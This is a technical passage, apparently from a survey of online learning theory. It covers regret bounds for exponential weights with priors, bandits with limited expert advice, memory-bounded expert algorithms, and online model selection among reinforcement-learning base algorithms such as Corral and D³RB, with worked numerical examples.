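Muehlebach and colleagues state a better rate, T^(D/(D+2)), but it does not follow from their theorem. For one state dimension and one input, their stated rate is √T, while minimizing the bound in their theorem gives T^(2/3).

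| D | Regret after a million steps, without constants | Increase in T needed to cut average regret tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| 5, as for the pendulum on a cart | 46,000 | 32,000 times |
| 10 | 139,000 | 10 million times |
| 25, as for the linear machine | 386,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ times |

In the parametrized case, regret is of order √T, so a hundred times as many steps are always enough to cut the average regret per step by a factor of ten. An engineer who can describe the machine with a formula and a few hundred unknown numbers has a far easier problem than one who knows only that its behavior is smooth. The algorithm for the infinite case is also impractical, because the learner must rebuild a huge net every M steps.

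### A prior over a continuous class

Exponential weights can also run on a continuous class without a net. The learner starts with a *prior* ν, a probability distribution over the policies, and multiplies the density at each policy by exp(ηG), where G is that policy's total reward so far.

The proof for finite pools needs only a new lower limit on W, which is now the average of exp(ηG) under the prior. For any other distribution ρ over the policies,

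ln W ≥ η · (average of G under ρ) − KL(ρ‖ν).

KL is the *relative entropy*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for reward distributions. It is the average, under ρ, of the logarithm of the ratio of ρ's density to ν's. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so with full information and the right learning rate, regret against the average policy in ρ is at most √((T/2) · KL(ρ‖ν)). If ν is uniform over N experts and ρ always picks the best one, KL is ln N, which gives the earlier bound.

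A single policy has probability zero under a continuous prior, so a ρ concentrated on it has infinite relative entropy to the prior. Spreading ρ over a small region around the policy avoids this. If the prior is uniform over d settings between 0 and 1, and ρ is uniform over a cube of side ε, the relative entropy is d ln(1/ε), which is the logarithm of the number of policies in the grid. Policies in the cube earn at most ε less per round than the original policy, so the total bound is the same as for the grid.

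The prior can improve on the grid when an engineer has a good guess about the best policy. For d = 5, ε = 1/T and a million rounds, KL is 69.1 under a uniform prior. Making the prior a thousand times as dense around the best policy lowers this to 62.2. KL is also small when good policies are common, because ρ can cover all of them. When ρ covers the best 1% of the prior, KL is ln 100, as in the earlier quantile bound.

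*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) applies this idea to machines with known linear dynamics. After each step, the learner sees the full cost function and can work out the outside disturbance from the next state. It can then calculate the path every policy would have taken, which lets it use one trajectory to score policies as well as models. The learner steers the machine along the weighted average of these paths. The machine cannot jump to the new average when the weights change, but exponential weights moves the average slowly enough that the corrections needed to follow it do not change the order of the regret.

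If the costs are *strongly convex*, meaning they curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the cost of the average path is lower than the average cost of the policies' paths. Xu proves that this saving offsets the added cost of both the learning and the corrections, so regret against ρ is at most a constant times KL(ρ‖ν), with no separate dependence on T. The learning rate does not depend on ρ, so a single run satisfies the bound for every ρ. Choosing ε = 1/T gives regret of order d ln T against a single policy with d settings. However, running the algorithm exactly requires averaging over the whole continuous class in every round, which is rarely possible without a convenient formula.

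## Consulting or remembering only part of the pool

A net or a prior describes a large class compactly, but the learner still consults every policy in the net, or averages over the whole class, in every round. This can be impractical even for a modest pool. *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice* (Saad and Blanchard, 2021) gives the examples of experts who charge for their opinions, large batteries of medical tests, and trained models that take a lot of computation to run.

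Seldin, Crammer and Bartlett (2013), in *Open Problem: Adversarial Multiarmed Bandits with Limited Advice*, asked what regret a learner can achieve if it may query only M of the N experts in each round. It was already known that a learner can achieve regret of order √(KT ln N) by querying all the experts, and √(NT) by querying only one, as if each expert were a separate arm. Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, solved the cases in between, up to logarithmic factors.

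### One round of Kale's algorithm

Kale's algorithm divides the N experts into N/M fixed groups of M and runs exponential weights, using losses, over all N. Each expert names a single article. If an expert gives probabilities instead, the learner draws one article according to those probabilities.

Suppose the news site has 1,000 experts and can query 100 per round, so there are ten groups. The learner then takes four steps:

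1. It draws a group with probability equal to the group's share of the total weight. Suppose it draws group 4, which has 20% of the weight.
2. It queries the 100 experts in group 4 and draws one of their articles, counting each expert in proportion to its weight. Suppose it draws article 3, which has half the group's weight behind it.
3. It shows the article and divides the loss by the probability of drawing both group 4 and article 3, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the visitor does not click, every expert in group 4 that named article 3 gets an estimated loss of 10. All other experts get 0.
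4. It multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss).

The division corrects for the random choice of both experts and action, so the estimates are again right on average. The learner cannot divide by the overall probability of showing article 3 instead, because that probability depends on the advice of groups it did not query.

The regret bound follows as for Exp4, except that each combination of a group and an action, instead of each action, adds at most 1 to the average squared loss estimate. There are N/M groups, and the M experts in a group can name at most min{K, M} different actions. Replacing K with the number of combinations gives an expected regret of at most

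√(2 · min{K, M} · (N/M) · T ln N).

### When extra queries help

For ten articles, 1,000 experts and a million visitors, regret has the following order, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is for full information, where *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) proved a bound of order √((N/M) · T ln N).

| Experts queried per round, M | Combinations of group and action | Regret, bandit feedback | Regret, full information |
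|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3,160 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,160 | 1,000 |

With bandit feedback and ten articles, querying ten experts instead of one does not improve the guarantee. The experts may each name a different article, and the one reward the learner observes is then evidence about only one expert. Once the number of queried experts M exceeds the number of articles K, some experts must name the same article. With 100 queries, each article is named by ten experts on average, so the learner can use one reward to score about ten experts. Under full information, the learner can score every queried expert, so extra queries help from the start.

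The threshold at K applies to experts who disagree as much as possible. If the ten experts in each group only ever named two articles between them, there would be 200 combinations instead of 1,000, and regret would be of order 14,100.

Kale's lower bound also counts how many experts one reward can test. All the experts name random articles, and one of them, hidden among the N, names articles with a slightly lower chance of a loss. Each round tests only those queried experts who named the article shown. That is one expert if M = 1 and about M/K if M is much larger than K. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret below order

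√(min{K, M/ln K} · (N/M) · T).

The ln K appears because random recommendations sometimes coincide. When ten experts each recommend one of ten articles at random, the most popular article usually gets two or three recommendations.

Kale also removed most of the logarithm from the upper bound by using a different rule for the weights, which replaces ln N with ln(8M/min{K, M}). The constant rises from √2 to 4, so when M is at most K, the new bound is lower only for pools of more than about 17 million experts. When M = N, the new bound becomes the √(KT ln(N/K)) bound for Exp4's original problem, which Chase and colleagues describe as a by-product of Kale's work on limited advice.

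If the number of queries per round is fixed, the upper and lower bounds on regret both grow as √N, where N is the number of experts. With ten articles, 100 queries per round and a million rounds, the bounds reach the order of T, the number of rounds, at ten million experts. In an infinite pool without structure, no finite number of queries per round is enough to keep regret below that order. To keep regret steady as a finite pool grows, the learner must query a constant fraction of the pool. A learner that cannot query that many experts can set a lower target, for example an expert in the best 1% of the pool, which 299 random draws will include with 95% probability.

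Some systems can consult only one model per round. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2026), in *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing*, study a recommendation service with several embedding models, which represent search queries and items as lists of numbers so a computer can match them. The service sends each search query to one model and sees only the item that model recommends. Dai and colleagues assume that queries, items and models share a particular mathematical structure, and use this structure to compete with policies that pick different models for different queries. Even so, their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of models.

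### Faster rates for forecasts that can be averaged

Regret can grow much more slowly than √T if the experts make numerical forecasts and the learner may average them. If two experts forecast 18 and 24 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 20, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The midpoint forecast of 21 has a squared error of 1. In general, the squared error of the midpoint is the average of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts, which in this example is 36/4 = 9.

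Saad and Blanchard's 2021 paper uses this saving for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner observes forecasts and outcomes for T training rounds and then commits to a way of forecasting. Its *excess risk* is how much its expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best expert. The loss must be strongly convex, and it must change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the forecast. Squared error meets both conditions if forecasts and outcomes are bounded.

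With full information, the learner drops every expert that is clearly worse than some other one. It then picks any remaining expert, finds the one whose forecasts differ most from that expert's, and forecasts the midpoint between the two.

To see why this works, suppose the two forecasts typically differ by d. Experts with similar forecasts have similar losses in every round, so the learner can estimate the gap between their average losses to within about d/√T. The chosen experts can therefore be worse than the best one by about d/√T, but predicting the midpoint of their forecasts lowers the loss by d²/4. The net excess, d/√T − d²/4, is at most 1/T for any d. Including the logarithm, the excess risk is of order (ln N)/T, whereas a learner that must pick a single expert cannot do better than 1/√T in general.

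If the learner can query only some of the experts, it must query at least two in the same round, because two experts' errors nearly cancel only when both forecast the same outcome. With two queries per round, each of the roughly N²/2 pairs gets about 2T/N² rounds. The excess risk is then of order N²/T or √(N/T), whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. For a million rounds, the first bound is smaller only for pools of up to about 100 experts. With M queries per round, the first bound improves to (N/M)²/T.

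A learner that can distribute a total of Q queries across rounds as it likes does better still, with excess risk of order N/Q up to logarithms, as with full information. Querying 100 experts in one round compares 4,950 pairs, while querying two in each of 50 rounds compares 50.

Saad and Blanchard prove that both parts of the method are necessary. Even with a pool of two experts, a learner that observes only one expert per training round, or uses only one for its final forecast, can have excess risk of order 1/√T with a probability of at least 10%.

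*Constant regret for sequence prediction with limited advice* (Saad and Blanchard, 2023) extended the fast rates to arbitrary sequences of outcomes, where the learner forecasts and learns in the same rounds. The loss must be bounded and *exp-concave*, a condition that squared error on bounded forecasts meets. A learner that averages two experts and observes the losses of M experts, with M at least 3, has regret of order (N/M) · ln N, which does not depend on T.

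Gilles Blanchard explains the algorithm in the lectures *Prediction with expert advice under budget constraints* (2023). The learner draws two experts according to their weights and forecasts the midpoint of their predictions. It uses the first expert's loss as a reference, queries M − 2 others at random, and scales up only the differences between their losses and the reference. For example, if the learner queries ten of 1,000 experts at random, the reference loss is 0.20, and a queried expert's loss is 0.23, its estimate is 0.20 + 100 × 0.03 = 3.2. Ordinary importance weighting would give 23. Experts the learner did not query get an estimate of 0.20. The estimates therefore have little noise when the experts agree. Disagreement adds noise, but it also increases the reduction in loss from forecasting the midpoint.

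For 1,000 experts and M = 10, this regret is of order 690 however long the game lasts, while the usual √(NT/M) is 10,000 after a million rounds and 100,000 after a hundred million. If the learner can observe only the two experts it averages, the regret guarantee rises to order N² ln N, or 6.9 million, which is smaller than √(NT) only after about 48 billion rounds.

None of this helps the news site, because no article lies halfway between two others. Fast rates also do not make an infinite pool manageable, because regret here grows in proportion to N/M. Blanchard's lectures give a lower bound of the same order.

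### Keeping records for only some experts

Kale's algorithm queries few experts but stores a weight for all of them. Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite restriction in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem*. Their learner sees every expert's loss in every round but can store only S numbers between rounds, with S smaller than N.

They proved that regret must then be at least of order √(NT/S), even if the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions. For a million experts and 100 million rounds, √(NT/S) is 10,000 if the learner can store a number for every expert, 100,000 if it can store 10,000 numbers, and a million if it can store 100.

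A small memory is enough when one expert never makes a mistake. Suppose a million experts answer yes-or-no questions. The learner takes 1,000 experts at a time, follows the majority, and drops any expert as soon as it is wrong. Each mistake by the learner removes at least half of the group, so ten mistakes empty it unless it contains the perfect expert. The learner therefore reaches the perfect expert after at most 1,000 groups and 10,000 mistakes.

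If even the best expert is often wrong, the learner needs a better rule for choosing which experts to keep. Identifying even an approximately best expert takes memory of order N, so the learner has to do nearly as well as the best expert without finding out which one that is.

Binghui Peng and Fred Zhang gave the first algorithm that achieves sublinear regret against an oblivious adversary with less than N memory. With memory √N, its regret grows as T^0.8. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (2023) lowered the exponent to about 0.67. Peng and Rubinstein's *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) achieved regret of √(NT/S) with memory S, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

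### Which experts to keep

Peng and Rubinstein's basic method divides the game into epochs of B rounds. The learner keeps a small pool of experts and adds about one random expert at the start of each epoch. During the epoch it runs exponential weights on the pool, and at the end it removes experts it no longer needs.

To decide whether to keep an expert, the learner compares the expert's total loss since joining with a demanding benchmark, the loss of someone who had followed the best *other* member of the pool in each epoch. If the expert does not beat this benchmark, the others *cover* it and the learner drops it. For example:

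| Expert | Loss in epoch 1 | Loss in epoch 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The learner drops C, although C has the lowest total. Following A and then B would have lost only 20, and exponential weights comes close to that because it restarts in each epoch. The rule also keeps the pool small, because the surviving experts' advantages must roughly double from one to the next and none can exceed T. After a million rounds, only about 20 experts can remain.

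The regret analysis asks what would have happened if the learner had drawn the best expert at the start of a given epoch:

- **The others would eventually have covered it.** In this case, the pool did about as well as the best expert over that stretch, even without it.
- **It would have stayed for good.** The learner may lose up to B in such an epoch. But each one gives it a chance of about 1/N of drawing the best expert, so there are only about N of these epochs before it does.

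Exponential weights adds about √B regret in each of the T/B epochs. Total regret is of order T/√B + NB, which is smallest when B is about (T/N)^(2/3). For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, this gives epochs of 100 rounds and regret of order 100,000.

This argument has a gap, because drawing the best expert could itself change which others are kept. Peng and Rubinstein close it by using only a small random sample of the pool to decide which experts to drop, so most experts never affect whether another is kept. To lower the regret to √(NT), they run several copies of the method with different epoch lengths, so that a copy with shorter epochs limits the loss when a long epoch goes badly.

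These results are little guide to how much memory a real system needs, because their memory bounds can include some power of ln(NT). For a million experts and 100 million rounds, ln(NT) is about 32, and its fourth power is larger than the number of experts.

The guarantee also assumes an oblivious adversary. Peng and Rubinstein prove that if the adversary sees which experts the learner has followed, memory of order √N, up to logarithms, is necessary and sufficient for the learner's average regret to approach zero. If the adversary also sees the learner's current probabilities, the learner needs memory of order N.

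Memory matters far less when each candidate is an arm with a fixed average reward, because the learner can forget an arm once it has proved bad. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) cites earlier work in which a learner achieves near-optimal regret in this setting with constant memory.

### Recent rounds and a second query

A learner can have low regret over a whole game and still do badly for a long stretch. With N = 100 experts and T = 1,000,000 rounds, a regret of √(NT) = 10,000 could come from 10,000 consecutive rounds in which the learner was always wrong and the best expert always right. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) studies learners that must keep regret low over every window of W consecutive rounds. These learners have limited queries as well as limited memory, and each expert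 is a separate arm.

An earlier result shows that if the learner observes only the expert it follows, its regret can be almost proportional to W, however much memory it has. For every fixed ε above 0, regret in some window must be at least of order W^(1−ε). A bad expert may become excellent for a short time, and the learner can notice only by following it. Checking often enough to catch every such change would add too much regret in ordinary rounds.

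A second query, which lets the learner observe one more expert without following it, removes the problem. Braverman and colleagues prove regret of order √(NW) over any W consecutive rounds with N experts, up to logarithmic factors, using memory that grows only as a power of a logarithm. For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, √(NW) is 1,000. An earlier algorithm had the same regret with two queries but kept records for all N experts.

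Their learner also keeps a small pool, drops experts that the others cover, and runs several copies of the method, with a top level that chooses among them. With one query, a copy that the top level rarely follows would learn little, as with nested policy classes. The learner solves this by using the second query to test experts and copies at random, whichever expert it is following, so the top level's choices do not affect what the copies learn.

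For a learner with only one query and no windows to satisfy, Braverman and colleagues prove regret of order N · T^(2/3), again with very little memory. This bound is below T only when T exceeds N³, or a billion rounds for 1,000 experts. They call it strictly stronger than an earlier bound of N^(1/4) · T^(3/4), which requires memory of order √N. The new bound does grow more slowly with T, but it is lower only when T exceeds N⁹, which is a billion rounds even for ten experts.

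Regret falls to √(NT) if the best expert's losses arrive in random order, whatever the other experts do. The learner follows one expert while its loss rate stays below a target, switches to another when it doesn't, and raises the target if every expert misses it. The learner may follow an expert that does well only for a while, but during that time the learner does better than the best expert, which makes up for the loss when the streak ends.

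## Choosing among reinforcement-learning algorithms that are still learning

The candidates in this section are M *base algorithms*, which are themselves learning. Unlike the experts in the earlier cases, whose quality did not depend on how often the learner followed them, a base algorithm usually improves only in the rounds when the learner follows it. If the learner rarely follows it, it stays undertrained, and its poor record is weak evidence about how good it could become. Engineers face this problem in reinforcement learning when they must choose a learning rate or a neural network before training starts.

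### A slow learner that ends up better

Suppose the news site has two base algorithms. The quick one earns 0.6 clicks per visitor from the start and never improves. The slow one earns 0.4 during its first 1,000 rounds of practice and 0.8 from then on. Over 10,000 visitors, different ways of using them give these totals:

| Method | Clicks |
|---|---|
| Quick algorithm alone | 6,000 |
| Slow algorithm alone | 7,600 |
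| Bandit algorithm for fixed arms | 5,980 |
| Alternating between the two | 6,600 |
| Keeping their regrets equal | 7,200 |

When two arms have fixed average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, an efficient bandit algorithm tries the worse arm only about 110 times in 10,000 rounds. Here, that is far too few for the slow algorithm to finish learning. By the usual measure, though, the bandit algorithm has almost no regret, because the slow algorithm never performed better than the other one during the game.

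*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a stricter benchmark, what each base algorithm would have earned running alone. By that measure, the bandit algorithm falls about 1,600 clicks short.

### Corral

No learner can meet this benchmark for every pair of base algorithms. Suppose only one of two base algorithms plays the good action, and each switches permanently to a useless action once the learner skips it for a round. The learner has to skip one of them in the first round, and half the time it skips the good one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret can be proportional to T in such cases, even when one base algorithm would have had constant regret on its own.

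They rule out these cases by limiting how much a base algorithm's regret can grow when its feedback is sparse. Their learner, Corral, gives every base algorithm an importance-weighted loss in every round. If Corral follows a base algorithm with probability p, that loss can be as large as 1/p. A base algorithm is *stable* with exponent α if its regret grows by a factor of at most (1/p)^α, where p is now the lowest probability it had during the game. With α = ½, a lowest probability of 1% allows a tenfold increase, as in the earlier example with nested policy classes. Most standard bandit algorithms are stable, at least after small changes.

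The learner must therefore keep p from becoming too small. Exp3 is a bad choice for the top level because its probabilities can shrink exponentially. A simple remedy is a floor q on each probability, but this forced exploration adds regret of about qT for each base algorithm. A base algorithm whose regret would be √T if run alone can still have regret of √(T/q) with the floor. The best compromise is q = T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, q is 1% and each of the two regret terms is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the base algorithm alone.

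Corral instead lowers the probabilities slowly. After a loss, it raises 1/p by at most the learning rate times the estimated loss. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and a base algorithm with p = 0.001 has a loss of 1, so its estimated loss is 1,000. Exp3 would divide its weight by e^10, or about 22,000, while Corral lowers its probability by at most 1%.

Corral still needs a floor on each base algorithm's probability, but 1/(MT) is enough, and the forced exploration then takes up only about one round in the whole game. Whenever a base algorithm's probability falls below half of its last recorded low, Corral raises that algorithm's learning rate so that its probability can recover quickly if it starts to do well. In a game of a million rounds, each increase is 7.5%, and the floor limits each algorithm to fewer than 20 increases, so its learning rate grows at most about fourfold.

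Corral can combine algorithms designed for different environments. Agarwal and colleagues use it to build a single learner with regret of order √T when contexts and losses are independent random draws, and of order T^(3/4) when an adversary chooses the losses but the contexts are still random.

Sharma and Suggala (2025) write in *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* that Corral adds regret of order √(MT) to that of the best base algorithm, where M is the number of base algorithms and T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, √(MT) is about 3,160 for ten base algorithms and 31,600 for a thousand. They also note that UCB, the standard upper-confidence-bound method, is stable only for some settings of its exploration parameter.

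*Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) replaces √(MT) with a term that grows only as (ln T)⁵ when rewards have fixed averages and the best arm belongs to just one base algorithm. This improvement matters only in extremely long games, because (ln T)⁵ is already about 500,000 for a million rounds, before the bound multiplies it by the number of arms and divides it by the gaps between them.

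### Balancing regret

From 2020 on, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Aldo Pacchiano and others developed a different approach, which follows whichever base algorithm has the least total regret so far. In the example, the best possible average is 0.8, so the quick algorithm loses 0.2 per round and the slow one loses 0.4 while it practices. To keep their regrets equal, the learner follows the quick one twice as often. After 3,000 rounds, the slow one has finished its 1,000 rounds of practice, and each has a regret of 400. From then on the slow one adds no regret, so the learner stays with it. Total regret is 800, twice what the slow algorithm would have had alone. With M base algorithms, total regret is at most about M times that of the best one.

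A real learner cannot follow this rule exactly, because it does not know that the best possible average is 0.8. In the original version of *regret balancing*, the engineer supplies a claimed regret bound for each base algorithm, usually of the form d√n after n rounds of use. In each round, the learner follows the base algorithm whose claimed bound is currently lowest. A base algorithm whose d is three times as large as another's therefore gets one ninth as many rounds.

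The learner also tests the claims. If a claim is true, the base algorithm's average reward plus d/√n is at least the best possible average, apart from noise. No other base algorithm can have an average above that. The claim for base algorithm i is therefore false if, for some j,

average reward of i + d/√n + noise allowance < average reward of j − noise allowance.

Suppose base algorithm i has averaged 0.60 over 900 rounds with a claimed d of 3. If the claim is true, the best possible average is at most 0.60 + 3/√900 = 0.70, or 0.72 after adding a noise allowance of 0.02. If another base algorithm has averaged 0.75, subtracting the same allowance leaves 0.73. This is above 0.72, so the claim fails.

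The original method drops any base algorithm that fails the test. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2024) explains that this makes the claims hard to set. If they are too low, the learner may drop the best base algorithm, and if they are too high, it may keep using bad ones. Proven bounds are usually far too high. An engineer could enter several copies of each base algorithm with different claims, but this increases M.

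### Estimating the bounds during the game

*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) removed the need for claims. Its first algorithm, D³RB, starts every base algorithm with the same low estimate of d. When a base algorithm fails the test, D³RB doubles that algorithm's estimate instead of dropping the algorithm. The second, ED²RB, computes the estimate directly by taking the largest amount by which another base algorithm's average reward exceeds this one's and multiplying it by √n. If one algorithm has averaged 0.60 over 400 rounds and the best of the others has averaged 0.75, the estimate is 0.15 × 20 = 3, before corrections for noise.

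The guarantee for D³RB uses the *regret coefficient*, which is a base algorithm's actual regret after n rounds of use divided by √n, or a fixed minimum of at least 1 if that is larger. For each base algorithm, take the highest value this coefficient reaches during the game. The lowest of these M values is d\*. With high probability, Pacchiano and colleagues prove, the regret of D³RB is

Õ(d\*M√T + d\*²√(MT)).

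The first term arises as it does in exact balancing, because each of the M base algorithms can have about as much regret as the best one. The second term comes from the test. Suppose the best base algorithm has had n rounds and a bad one still has an estimate of 1. Balancing then gives the bad one d\*²n rounds. The best one's average can be d\*/√n below the optimum, so the bad one can lose about that much per round without failing the test. Over d\*²n rounds it loses about d\*³√n, which is d\*² times the square root of the number of rounds it has had. Adding this up over all M gives at most d\*²√(MT).

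A slow start therefore raises the regret bound even in long games. In the example, the slow algorithm's coefficient peaks at 400/√1,000, or 12.6, so d\* is 12.6 in any game of at least 10,000 rounds. For a million rounds the bound is about 252,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, while the quick algorithm alone would have a regret of 200,000. The bound falls below the quick algorithm's regret only after about 1.6 million rounds. Part of the increase from a slow start is unavoidable because, as Zhu and Nowak showed for nested linear classes, no learner can match the ideal rate for every class at once.

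Another advantage of D³RB over Corral is that it competes with the regret each base algorithm actually has in the current run, while Corral's guarantee holds only on average. This regret can vary greatly from run to run. For example, an algorithm that explores too little may find the best action early or never find it. A learner with two such algorithms can use whichever does better in that run. In a simulation by Pacchiano and colleagues with two versions of UCB, ED²RB had lower average regret than either version alone.

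The candidates can be copies of one algorithm with different random seeds. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, calculate how many copies are enough. If each copy fails independently in 30% of runs, all four copies in a set of four fail in 0.8% of runs.

### Using a prior instead

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) estimates regret using a prior distribution over the average rewards of all actions. In each round, the learner draws one set of averages from the *posterior*, which is the prior updated with all the rewards so far. It computes how much regret each base algorithm would have if those averages were true, then follows the algorithm with the least regret.

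Suppose a draw from the posterior gives three actions average rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The first base algorithm has taken action 1 in 60 rounds and action 2 in 40, so its estimated regret is 60 × 0.2 = 12. The second has taken action 3 in 30 rounds, so its estimated regret is 30 × 0.3 = 9. The learner follows the second because its estimated regret is lower, which gives that algorithm more data to learn from. Every reward updates the posterior, whichever base algorithm chose the action, so the learner compares the algorithms using all the data.

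The stated regret is

Õ(d\*M√T + √(MT)),

averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Here d\* is the best base algorithm's coefficient in the least favorable of those environments. For d\* = 10, ten base algorithms and a million rounds, this is about 103,000, compared with 416,000 for D³RB, again without constants and logarithms.

The guarantee assumes that the prior is correct, which engineers can rarely know. The proof also has a gap. One lemma assumes that the base algorithm with the least total regret also has low regret per round, but a bad algorithm that the learner has seldom followed can have low total regret and high regret per round. The rate remains plausible, since exact balancing has no squared term either. In experiments, Afshar and colleagues found that a learner with a wrong prior did better if at least one base algorithm had a correct prior and the base algorithms shared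 data.

### Tests in deep reinforcement learning

The theory for these methods assumes simple base algorithms, but they are mainly used to train neural networks. A round is then usually one *episode*, such as one attempt by a simulated robot to walk.

Afshar and Pacchiano (2024) trained a simulated humanoid with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using ten copies with learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0000005 as the base algorithms. They compared six top-level learners, with three random seeds each: D³RB, ED²RB, the original regret balancing, Corral, UCB and Exp3. D³RB and ED²RB earned the most reward. UCB settled on a learning rate that was best early in training and kept using it after others had become better, the same mistake as in the example with two algorithms. The original regret balancing, Corral and Exp3 kept spreading their episodes over all ten learning rates, although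 Corral found a good one near the end.

Their study of December 2025 repeated the comparison with five learning rates on three simulated robots, again with three seeds. UCB led at first and then stopped improving, while D³RB and ED²RB finished ahead. The study also used D³RB to choose among three neural networks for playing Atari games. The table shows the share of training that each network received:

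| Game | Network 1 | Network 2, best when trained alone | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

D³RB performed about as well as the best network trained alone, but that network received only about half of the training, even with just three candidates. This is because balancing gives each base algorithm rounds in proportion to 1/d², to the extent that its estimates of the coefficient d are right. In Pong, training shares of 58% and 21% correspond to coefficients that differ by a factor of only 1.7.

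*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to reward functions. A robot hand that earns a reward only when it completes a task gets too little feedback to learn from, so engineers add *shaping rewards* for useful intermediate steps. Badly chosen shaping rewards can teach the robot the wrong thing. ORSO has the language model GPT-4 write several candidate reward functions and trains a separate policy with each. After every short stretch of training, it scores the policy it just trained on the original task and chooses which policy to train next.

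Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to manipulating objects with a robot hand. They gave it 4, 8 or 16 candidate reward functions and a budget equal to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs, and ran each combination with three seeds. At the largest budget, ORSO achieved 56% more task reward than training every candidate to the end, and it did better than reward functions written by human experts. They estimated that ORSO on one graphics processor reached the experts' level about as fast as full training of every candidate did on up to eight.

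D³RB was the best of five selection methods on average, with Exp3 close behind. The difference was clearer in a test with 48 and 96 candidate reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The budget was 15 full training runs, so dividing it equally among 96 candidates would give each only 16% of a run. D³RB consistently found a good reward function. UCB and the greedier methods often committed to a poor one, while Exp3 explored for too long.

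Zhang and colleagues also prove a better bound for D³RB, which depends on the best base algorithm's final coefficient instead of its highest. The bound assumes that after any equal amount of practice, the best base algorithm has earned at least as much reward as every other. They present the bound as a guarantee for algorithms that start slowly, but the slow algorithm in the example violates this assumption because the quick one is ahead early on.

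These results support estimating regret from data, but the evidence is limited. Most of the comparisons used three seeds, and Pacchiano, who helped design D³RB, co-authored all three studies.

### Choosing which policies to fine-tune

Sometimes the candidates have already had some training. For example, an engineer can train robot policies on recorded data and then improve them with a limited amount of practice on the real robot. This practice both shows which policies are good and makes them better. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how to divide it among the candidates when only the best policy found by the end counts.

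This makes risks worth taking when enough practice remains. In one of their examples, practice with one candidate produces a policy of value 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Practice with another produces a policy of value 3 one time in ten, 2 one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. With one round left and nothing found so far, the first candidate is better. With three rounds left, it is slightly better to start with the second, because there will probably be time to get a 1 later.

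The method fits a straight line to each candidate's recent scores and extends it a few rounds ahead to predict a score, with a margin of error. It then trains the candidate whose predicted score needs the smallest multiple of its margin added to reach the best score found so far. A candidate can therefore get more training either because its scores are improving or because they are hard to predict.

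The experiments covered 23 datasets for simulated robots, with 16 candidates each and four seeds. The budget of a million steps allowed 200 rounds of fine-tuning and evaluation. A score of 0 means no better than random actions, and 100 means as good as the best policy that any division of the budget could have produced.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best candidate without fine-tuning | 28.6 |
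| Fine-tuning all candidates equally | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning one random candidate | 64.3 |
| Active selection | 82.3 |

Equal shares worked well on easy tasks but gave each candidate only about 12 rounds, too few for walking robots, which improve only after long practice. On a one-legged hopping robot, equal shares scored 34, a single random candidate 53 and active selection 87. Active selection scored lower on a swimming robot (65) and a four-legged one (54). Policies for these two robots often showed no progress for a long time, so the forecasts did not help it choose among candidates, and it could use up the budget trying them all.

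Bozkurt and colleagues also derive a lower bound on regret for M candidates and n rounds of fine-tuning. They assume that every policy's value is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so past results don't help the learner choose. The benchmark is the highest of M(n + 1) values, while the learner sees only about n + 1 of them. Their bound is

σ · (√(ln(M(n + 1))/(π ln 2)) − √(2 ln(n + 1))).

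The bound is positive only if M exceeds (n + 1)^q, where q = 2π ln 2 − 1 ≈ 3.36, not 1.95 as they state. For 200 rounds, that means more than 50 million candidates. The bound therefore gives no information in the cases they study, where M is at most n. Regret in this model is still positive, at about 0.8σ for 16 candidates and 200 rounds, and it grows with the number of candidates because the best of more draws is luckier.

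### Training several candidates per round

A learner can avoid some of these difficulties if it can train base algorithms whose decisions it does not follow. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner can train up to B of the M base algorithms in each round but uses the decision of only one.

The M-LCB algorithm computes a range for each base algorithm's loss. It trains the B base algorithms with the lowest lower limits, which might turn out best. Among these, it uses the one with the lowest upper limit to make the actual decisions, because that is the safest choice for now. M-LCB can therefore train a promising base algorithm that has had little training without using its decisions. Because a base algorithm's latest decision may be unusually bad, M-LCB uses an average of its past decisions or picks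 one of them at random.
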